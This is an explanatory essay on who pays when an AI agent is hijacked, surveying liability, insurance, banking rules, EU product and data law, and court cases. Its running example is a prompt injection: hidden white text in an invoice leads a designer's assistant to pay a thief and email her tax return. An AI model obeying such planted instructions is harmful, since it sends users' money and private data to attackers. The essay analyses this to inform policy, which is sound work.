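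Suppose the designer hires a bookkeeping firm, and the firm's agent opens the invoice. The firm chose the agent, connected it to her accounts and profits from using it. The firm also knows that a bookkeeper has no reason to send a client's tax return to a printing company, while the model's developer can't know such things about every possible use. She has a contract with the firm and may not know whose model it uses. She could claim against the firm, which could then recover from its suppliers if their product was at fault.

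The last part may not work in practice. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies' models account for over 80% of business use. A small bookkeeping firm will probably have to accept its supplier's terms, even if they exclude such losses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can reduce a harm, a party with no exposure to it will invest too little in reducing it. Making only the deployer pay could lead the companies that build models and harnesses to underinvest in this way.

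The rule also gives a strange result in the original example, where the designer uses a consumer assistant for her own work. She is self-employed, so she could count as the deploying business and be responsible for her own loss. The argument for deployer liability assumes a business that can configure and monitor the agent, so it doesn't apply well to someone who only pressed "Connect."

### Responsibility for users

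A user knows what her files are worth, decides what to connect and benefits from the agent's work. If she pays for her own losses, she has a reason to keep her tax returns out of the agent's reach and set a sensible spending limit. Cautious users also don't subsidize someone who gives an agent unlimited access to a business account, and the platform can offer powerful tools to people who understand them without preparing for the least careful customer.

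This reasoning covers only risks that a user can recognize and control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that negligence usually requires foreseeable harm, and that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single request. A user who asks an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one, but not everything else it might do. As the dangers become better known, people may expect users to take more care.

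User responsibility also does little for outsiders. A hijacked assistant might leak the contracts of the designer's clients or forward the hostile message to her contacts. Anderson and Moore recount the economist Hal Varian's observation that a consumer might spend $20 to stop a virus from destroying her own disk, but not to stop it from attacking somebody else. A rule that leaves users with only their own losses likewise gives them little reason to protect others.

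### Insurance and shared funds

Insurance can compensate victims even when nobody was careless and no fix exists. It can also encourage prevention. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, which was then a new fire hazard. An insurer could similarly charge an agent's maker a lower premium if the agent's harness resists attacks or withholds unnecessary permissions.

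Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose building compensation into each job an agent does. Their design, the Agentic Risk Standard, works differently depending on what the user could lose:

- If she risks only the agent's fee, for example when it prepares a slide deck, a third party holds the fee until someone has checked the work.
- If the agent needs her money before anyone can check the result, as in currency trading, an underwriter prices the risk and promises to repay specified losses. The agent's provider may have to put up money of its own, which it forfeits if the job fails in a way the agreement covers.

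Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, presents the standard as a response to nobody having to repay the user. That is too sweeping, since banks and card companies already refund losses from some failures, though not all. The standard could suit a $940 payment but is much less suited to the tax return, because Hua and colleagues focus on monetary losses and their design requires that someone can verify the job went wrong.

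Insurers also have trouble with losses that happen together. In the example with a million users, a 0.1% yearly risk might mean about 1,000 separate hijackings every year, costing $2 million in total, or it could mean a 1% chance each year of an attack that hijacks a tenth of all users at once. The average yearly loss is the same, but the attack would cost 100,000 users $200 million, which is 100 years of premiums for an insurer that collects $2 million a year.

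This danger is realistic because many agents use the same few models, and some attacks work on several of them. Trout and colleagues report that specialized AI policies currently pay at most $50 million. Some insurers are excluding generative AI from their general policies. For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest a fund shared by AI developers, with governments covering what the fund can't. Contributions need to reflect each company's record, or careful companies will pay for careless ones.

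Even with insurance, someone still has to find out who was at fault. Trout and colleagues explain that without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the surrounding software caused a failure. If hidden instructions on a web page were involved, they may be gone by the time anyone looks.

### Careless users

The objection that platform liability rewards carelessness is correct for the simplest form of strict liability, where the platform always pays in full and users have no financial reason to take care. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe a standard remedy: reducing or refusing compensation to victims who took too little care.

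The remedy depends on what a user should have to do. In the example, checking every invoice costs five times as much as it saves, so the designer shouldn't lose her claim for failing to look for white text. But if she removed a spending limit after a clear warning, the platform could still owe her the $2,000 she would have lost with the limit in place, and she would bear the rest. Approving a routine prompt should count against her much less, since the platform knows that people approve nearly all of them.

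Sometimes several people could each have prevented the loss with little effort. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, includes a case in which a restaurant owner shares a server with his neighbor, who runs an online store. The neighbor manages the server and has ignored two emails recommending free backups and clear labels. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the neighbor's data. The system deletes old files, most of them the neighbor's, without asking. Its maker could easily have made it request consent first.

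Looking for a single cheapest cost avoider doesn't help much here, because all three precautions were cheap. Dividing the loss by fault gives each party some reason to do better, but it requires a longer and more expensive dispute, which could easily cost more than the $940 at stake.

### Small developers and open source

An open-source project that gives its harness away has no sales revenue to pay compensation from. If 100,000 people used the harness and faced the same risk as in the example, strict liability would cost the project an average of $200,000 a year. Its volunteers might reasonably stop publishing. Large companies could afford the liability, but users might be left with fewer products to choose from.

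Placing liability on whoever operates or sells an agent avoids much of this. A company that hosts an open-source harness for paying customers would be liable, but the people who wrote the code wouldn't be. Someone who installs it on her own laptop would bear her own losses. This is harsh for a user who doesn't understand the risk, and a company might publish its harness as open source mainly to escape liability. The rule would therefore have to account for who controls updates and earns money from the product, whatever the code's license.

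Small commercial developers need a different solution, because they do sell to users and their mistakes can be just as harmful. Compulsory insurance would pay victims even if the developer goes out of business. *Delegation Rights* suggests that high-risk providers might have to carry insurance or post a bond. But premiums for a product with no track record could be high enough to keep it off the market.

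### Locked-down products

A platform that pays for every loss may forbid anything it can't easily control. It could reject other companies' extensions, allow payments only to its own list of merchants, or block people from connecting a competitor's agent. Some of these restrictions would prevent attacks, but others would mainly protect the platform's business. Anderson and Moore describe a common pattern in which platform companies neglect security while competing for customers, then add excessive security to lock them in.

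*Delegation Rights* addresses part of this problem by proposing to hold a website or service that hosts agents responsible if it uses security as a pretext to favor its own agents. The host would have to record its reasons for refusing a certified outside agent. Platforms could also offer an unlocked mode in which users accept more of the risk. Users have a real choice only if the ordinary mode is useful enough for everyday work. As with approval prompts, the agent must not be able to turn on the unlocked mode itself.

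### What endpoint history suggests about liability

Platforms can evidently improve their security without being liable for failures. Software makers mostly avoided paying for security failures, yet users' devices became safer. Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall and included antivirus without any general duty to compensate people whose computers were infected by a worm. AI companies have likewise reduced the success rate of attacks on their agents, although it isn't settled who pays when an agent is hijacked.

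That doesn't show that the improvement came soon enough. The firewall, for example, came on by default only after Blaster had spread. Anderson and Moore wrote in 2006 that software makers had succeeded in "dumping most software risks" and judged the result far from ideal for society. They also doubted that Microsoft could have bought insurance if the law had made it liable, because a single flaw could affect so many customers at once. Nobody knows whether liability would have brought better defaults earlier or driven useful products off the market.

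The public pressure that moved Microsoft may also be weaker for agents. Worms crashed computers and clogged networks, so customers, journalists and governments knew about them within hours. A concealed hijacking of an agent may cause no outage and draw no complaints. A platform could then leave the flaw in place and lose little business. In such cases, liability would have no more effect than public pressure unless the platform also had to look for hijackings and tell the people affected.

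## What the law says about losses from a hijacked agent

As the law stands in December 2026, the designer would probably have a better chance of recovering the $940 from her bank than from the company behind her assistant. For the tax return, her most promising claim is under European data protection law, if it applies to her. Few of the relevant rules mention AI agents, so much depends on how courts apply words like "authorized" and "defective" to software that follows a stranger's instructions.

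### The assistant's terms of service

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions its Dots agents take and the content they share "on your behalf." Users must also supervise the agents, monitor their own accounts and take payment errors to their bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, dates the section on Dots to September 30.

The section doesn't mention hijacking. The designer could argue that an assistant sending her tax return to a thief isn't acting on her behalf, and courts often interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. Even if she won that point, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) exclude indirect losses and cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees for the service. At $20 a month, the cap is $240. The terms require individual arbitration for most disputes,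 though she could take a claim for $940 to a small claims court.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also make users responsible for "all Actions," warn that these may not "operate as you intended," and cap the company's liability at $100 or six months' fees. Retailers are adopting similar terms. Since March 2026, Target's terms have treated purchases by an authorized shopping agent as the customer's own, according to TechSpot. Meta's Muse offers some purchase protection, but hijacking isn't among the four kinds of problem listed in PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*.

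Software companies have limited their liability in this way for decades, and American courts have often let them. In one case, a construction company called Mortenson used faulty bidding software and submitted a bid that was $1.95 million too low. In 2000 Washington's supreme court enforced the software's license, which limited compensation to its price.

California law, which governs OpenAI's terms, doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or willful injury. Some consumer protections, including those for electronic payments, also apply whatever the customer has agreed to.

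### Who made the payment under American law

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover debit cards and many electronic transfers from personal accounts. If a thief uses a stolen card or password, the customer normally loses at most $50 if she tells her bank within two business days of learning of the theft, or $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she doesn't report a fraudulent transfer within 60 days after the bank sends her statement. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains these limits.

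The limits on a consumer's liability for electronic fund transfers apply only to "unauthorized" transfers. Under the definition quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer "furnished" with a means of access to the account, such as a card or password, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission.

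The designer's claim therefore depends on who initiated the $940 payment:

| Who initiated it | Argument | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | He used the assistant as a thief uses a stolen card | The bank, apart from the customer's limited share |
| The assistant's maker | She gave the company access to her account, and its software exceeded her instructions | The designer |
| The designer | The assistant is her tool, as a web browser would be | The designer |

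The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives some support to the second argument. If a consumer gives her card to a relative or co-worker who spends more than she allowed, she is fully liable until she notifies the bank. But the interpretation counts a transfer as unauthorized if the person who made it got the card through fraud or robbery.

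A court would have to decide whether hijacking an agent is more like stealing a card or lying to a relative the owner trusted with it. The hidden paragraph seems closer to theft, because the attacker chose both the amount and the destination. But he never obtained the card, and a bank could argue that he only deceived the agent the designer had trusted with it. *New Reg E Liability* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns that banks could end up covering agents' mistakes without having planned to.

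The evidence may also be hard to get. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what its user authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The designer might need the assistant's logs to show that she asked it only to pay the week's bills.

### Banks change their terms

Several large American banks have tried to settle by contract who bears the losses. On November 24, Wells Fargo began treating an agent's instructions as "authorized directly by you, without further verification" (Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026). Citibank's terms make customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to a Korean news report (송, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임*, 2026). Some banks are tightening their terms while building their own AI assistants (Colliander, *Bankerna*, 2026). Banks have also been detecting other companies'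 agents and removing them from customers' accounts (PYMNTS, *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts*, 2026).

These terms can't remove Regulation E's protections. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) explain that a bank can't rely on an agreement that waives them, including one that does so when a customer has shared account information with someone else. A customer's carelessness doesn't increase her liability. A bank can still argue that the designer furnished access to her account, because that exception is in the regulation itself. On December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents are unfair.

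Regulation E might not protect the designer, because she is self-employed and the regulation doesn't cover accounts held mainly for business. For many transfers from a business account, liability under commercial law depends on whether she authorized the payment and, if not, whether the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that she had agreed to. *EFTA Coverage of Modern Consumer Wire Transfers* (Gygi, 2025) describes a perceived loophole that leaves even consumers to bear the full loss on wire transfers, though New York's attorney general disputes that reading of the law.

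A credit card would limit the designer's liability for unauthorized charges to $50, even if she uses it for business. But the definition of "unauthorized" is narrower than Regulation E's. A charge doesn't count as unauthorized if the person making it had "apparent authority," meaning the cardholder's own conduct made it reasonable to think that person had permission. The designer may have created that appearance by connecting her card to the assistant.

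Her position also gets worse if she approves the payment when the assistant asks. Regulation E generally doesn't cover a payment that a scammer persuades the customer to make. If she approves $240 for the printing company without noticing that the account number belongs to a thief, the bank can argue that she authorized the transfer.

### Refunds in the UK and the EU

British and EU law treat a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it. Banks must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. They can make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU, or all of it if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Showing that someone used her card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove that she consented. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, usually two independent proofs of identity, she bears none of the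 loss unless she acted fraudulently.

If the assistant paid £940 without asking, the designer could argue that she never consented to that payment. Her bank would probably reply that she consented in advance by connecting the assistant. Neither the British nor the EU rules settle this question for agents. The British protections cover very small businesses as well as consumers, while each EU country can decide whether to extend the EU protections to very small businesses.

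Payment rules already cover one kind of intermediary that resembles an agent's maker, the payment initiation service. This is a regulated company that starts payments from a customer's bank account at her request. If a payment it started was unauthorized, the bank refunds the customer first, and the service must then compensate the bank if it was responsible. An agent company licensed as a payment initiation service would therefore pay for some hijackings without the customer having to sue it.

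### Britain's scheme for tricked payers

Since October 7, 2024, banks in Britain have also had to reimburse victims of authorized push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending a bank transfer. The scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities, so the designer would qualify. It applies to transfers within the UK and pays up to £85,000 per claim.

Suppose the designer approves a transfer of £940 to the printing company, but the invoice contains a thief's account number:

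1. She reports the fraud to her bank, which normally has five business days to reimburse her, not counting time spent waiting for information.
2. The bank can deduct up to £100, so she receives at least £840.
3. The bank that held the thief's account pays half of this, leaving each bank with £420.

The bank can refuse if she was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning that the payment was probably a scam. The deduction and this exception don't apply to customers whose circumstances made them especially vulnerable to the fraud. The scheme gives victims some reason to be careful without making them prove that either bank was at fault.

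The scheme is a useful model for agents because it compensates the victim first and divides the cost by a fixed rule. Charging the receiving bank also gives it a reason to close criminals' accounts. But the scheme charges only the two banks, not any technology company that carried the scam. A version for agents could also charge the company that operates the harness, since it can compare an invoice's account number with earlier ones. Deciding that company's share would be difficult, and the scheme still wouldn't pay for the tax return.

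Britain's existing scheme might not cover a theft carried out through the hidden paragraph, because it requires the criminal to deceive the customer, and here he deceives only her assistant. If the designer sees an approval prompt and approves the wrong account, her claim becomes stronger in Britain, because the thief has now deceived her too, but weaker in America, because she authorized the transfer. The British scheme also excludes card payments, so the thief could avoid it by using a payment link that charges her card.

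In November 2025, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on new payment rules that would make banks refund customers tricked by someone impersonating their bank. An online platform that knew about fraudulent content and didn't remove it could have to compensate the bank. These rules don't apply yet, and the refund wouldn't cover a scam by a fake printing company.

### Europe's revised Product Liability Directive

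The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't at fault. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026 (corrected in May from December 9). EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older rules cover earlier products, and it may be hard to say when a frequently updated assistant becomes a new product.

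The directive expressly covers software, and its introductory text says this includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet. The company that sells the assistant would be its manufacturer. A separate model developer could also be liable, as the maker of a component, if the model made the assistant defective. Free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

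A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use and relevant cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer that can still update its software may also be liable for a defect caused by an update or by the lack of one needed for safety.

Several other provisions would help someone in the designer's position:

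- A criminal's part in causing the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, though the user's own fault can.
- The manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract, so a $100 cap wouldn't limit a claim under the directive.
- If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
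- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.

She would still have to persuade a court that an assistant which resists nearly every attack is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The company could cite its warnings and the assistant's low attack success rate, while she could cite a safeguard it left out, such as holding the first payment to a new account. But the existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect.

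The company has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defense looks weak for prompt injection. PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent* reports that in July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that attackers might trick agents into revealing private information. He added that they might do so "in ways we can't predict," and a company could cite that remark if a particular attack was new. But the defense does not cover a discoverable defect just because nobody knew how to fix it.

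The designer's main obstacle is the type of loss she suffered. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. Under its introductory text, purely financial losses and privacy violations don't create liability by themselves. So the directive would probably cover neither the $940 nor the stolen tax return, even if the assistant were clearly defective. If the hidden paragraph had made the assistant delete her family photographs, she could claim the cost of recovering them, but not the cost of recovering deleted client work.

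### European data protection and security rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is better suited to the tax return. It requires companies that control personal data to secure it appropriately, and lets people claim compensation if a violation causes them financial loss or distress. The EU's highest court ruled on a similar case in December 2023, after hackers stole personal data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organization holding the data must prove its security was appropriate. It also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm.

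If the company that makes the assistant is legally responsible for how it handles the designer's tax return, the company would have to justify letting the assistant email the file to a stranger. The company might reply that she controls what happens to her own files. She would also have to prove that she was harmed, and the compensation for distress might be small.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It took effect in stages:

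- Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, more information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also tell affected users.
- From December 11, 2027, new products must meet broader requirements, including secure default settings and security updates throughout a stated support period.

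The notice to users could help the designer, who might otherwise never learn of a concealed theft. But an assistant that runs entirely as a web service may fall outside the act, which covers remote services mainly when an installed product depends on them. The act doesn't give victims compensation, but it can help them in a lawsuit, because violating one of its mandatory security requirements can lead a court to presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

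The EU's AI Act has a similar limit. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to force a developer to improve its defenses, and an investigation might uncover useful evidence. The designer could complain to a regulator but would receive no share of a fine.

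In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, including claims for losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. The designer can still sue under national negligence law, but without the proposed disclosure rules or presumption.

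### Negligence and product liability in the United States

To win a negligence claim in the United States, the designer would have to show that the assistant's maker owed her a duty of care and caused her loss by failing to take reasonable precautions. A criminal's involvement doesn't necessarily excuse the company if the crime was foreseeable, and public warnings about prompt injection suggest that it was.

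The economic loss rule is a greater obstacle. In many states, someone who suffers only financial loss from a product must generally rely on their contract instead of negligence or product liability law. The $940 is a purely financial loss, and her contract caps liability. For the stolen tax return, she may have to show more than a risk of identity theft, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a risk of future harm alone doesn't entitle someone to damages in federal court.

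American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot service. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claim concerned its design. A mother had sued over her son's death, so she didn't face the economic loss rule, which would be an obstacle for the designer.

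The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy, published in March 2023, proposed changing this allocation of losses through legislation that would make software makers liable when they failed to take reasonable security precautions. The law would have stopped companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and protected companies that followed secure development practices. The proposal closely resembles negligence liability with a safe harbor. Congress had not passed such a law when President Biden left office in January 2025. That June, President Trump removed requirements from a Biden order that would have made companies selling software to the government submit evidence of secure development.

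The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which may include poor security. According to CBS News, the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands don't establish that either company broke the law.

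An FTC case could lead to better safeguards or more accurate claims about an agent's safety, but the designer can't sue under the FTC Act herself. The FTC has also had a harder time getting refunds since 2021, when the Supreme Court limited one of its main ways of getting them.

### What courts have decided about automated systems

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after traveling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision supports holding a business responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, but it is less helpful when a customer's own assistant follows a criminal's instructions.

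Singapore's highest court considered automated trading in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Errors in a cryptocurrency exchange's systems had led software to trade at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court held that the reversal broke the exchange's contract. To decide whether there had been a legally relevant mistake, it examined what the trading software's programmer knew when writing it, because the software followed fixed rules. That approach is hard to apply to an agent whose next step depends on text its developer has never seen.

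In a third case, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026 against Perplexity, whose Comet browser shopped on Amazon using customers' accounts. The judge found that Amazon was likely to prove that Comet needed Amazon's permission, as well as the customer's, to access the site. Perplexity appealed. The reasoning could help banks that want to keep agents out of customers' accounts, but it doesn't decide who pays for a loss when an agent already has access.

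None of these three cases concerns prompt injection. Lawyers expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits, Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports. Until courts rule on such a case, the likely results for the designer are these, assuming that she lives where each rule applies and that nobody catches the thief:

| Rule | $940 payment (or its local equivalent) | Stolen tax return |
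|---|---|---|
| Assistant's US terms | Mostly the designer, with any claim capped | The designer |
| US Regulation E, personal account | Uncertain: the bank if the attacker initiated the payment, otherwise the designer | Not covered |
| US credit card rules | Uncertain: the card issuer above $50, unless the assistant had apparent authority | Not covered |
| US business account | Uncertain, depending on her authorization and the bank's security procedure | Not covered |
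| UK and EU rules on unauthorized payments | Probably the bank if she never approved the payment, though her advance permission may count against her | Not covered |
| UK reimbursement scheme | The two banks equally, less up to £100, if the thief deceived her into sending a bank transfer | Not covered |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The designer, because it excludes purely financial loss | The designer, because it excludes privacy violations |
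| GDPR | Uncertain, and only if a data protection violation caused the loss | The assistant's maker, if it is legally responsible for the data, can't justify its security and caused her harm |
| Cyber Resilience Act and EU AI Act | The designer, because neither provides compensation | The designer, for the same reason |
| US negligence and product liability | Probably the designer | Probably the designer, unless she can prove actual harm |
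| FTC action | The designer, unless a case leads to refunds | The designer, unless a case leads to compensation |
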